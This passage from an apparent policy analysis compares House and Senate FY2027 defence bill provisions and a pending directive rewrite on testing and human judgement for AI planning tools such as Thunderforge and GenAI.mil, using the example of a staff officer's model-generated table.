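| Would the commander have to learn that a model wrote the table? | Only if the department's new policy said so | The committee's summary mentions no such duty |

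The word "intended" matters most for the House text. Thunderforge is clearly intended to support operational planning. GenAI.mil is intended for almost everything, and its managers could argue that it was never meant to influence decisions on force. The department weakened that argument when it listed planning among the uses of ChatGPT Mil. If the argument succeeded anyway, the new rules would create the wrong incentive, because a staff could avoid them by using a general chatbot instead of the tested planning tool.

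The phrase "materially influence" limits coverage less than it seems to, because a system is covered if it is intended to "support" a decision, and "support" has no threshold. Even a program that only tidies the slides supports the commander's decision in some sense. The department would therefore have to set the threshold when it sorts systems into categories, ideally based on how much harm a wrong answer could do before anyone noticed it.

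Whether the Senate text's requirement for human judgement applies depends largely on whether the escort counts as an attack. Sending ships to protect merchant vessels is not an attack, even if a battle follows. If the model proposed that the escorts begin by sinking a patrol boat, the major would be planning an attack and the requirement would apply. The invented sailing time would be equally dangerous in either plan.

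Neither text would require the major to rank the plans before consulting the model, trace each number to a source, or test the table for slant. The department could add these duties under the House bill, and the duty to trace numbers would fit naturally in its rules on "traceability". The House text is the better starting point for staff advice because it specifically mentions planning. Combined with the Senate's repository, it could give staffs tested tools and some knowledge of how those tools fail.

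### The overdue rewrite and the unfinished act

On 5 June President Trump ordered the directive to be rewritten within 90 days. This was the day after the House committee approved its bill and five days before the Senate committee finished its own. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) sent Pete Hegseth six questions about the rewrite. He feared that haste would weaken testing and human judgement, and that a rival might trick a hastily fielded system into harming civilians or friendly troops to make an ally withdraw access to its bases or airspace.

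Two of Gallego's questions covered advisory tools. One was about friendly fire, and in the other he asked which specialists in civilian harm the department had assigned to address the risks of both decision-support systems and weapons. The remaining questions concerned enemy manipulation, civilians in host nations, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. Gallego wanted answers by 26 June, but none appears to be public. He did not ask about operational plans, so even full answers might not have covered the major's table.

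The rewrite, due on 3 September, still appears to be unpublished. The department has moved faster on organisation. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new command for military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Bondar and Mande had hoped such a command would take charge of the software that directs drones. On 2 December Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) reported that an internal memo had set dates for establishing the command.

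The bills are further along than the directive but are not law. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the House committee approved its bill on the night of 4 June, and JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that the approved bill still included section 1513. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) shows that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's was still the committee's draft. No agreed text appears to be public. The two chambers could keep either set of provisions, merge them or drop both.

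Even quick agreement on the House provision would not help staffs soon. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, the department would have to give Congress a progress report by late June 2027 and the finished policies by the end of that year. It would also let the department continue all current activities while it writes the policies, so headquarters could keep using untested planning tools.
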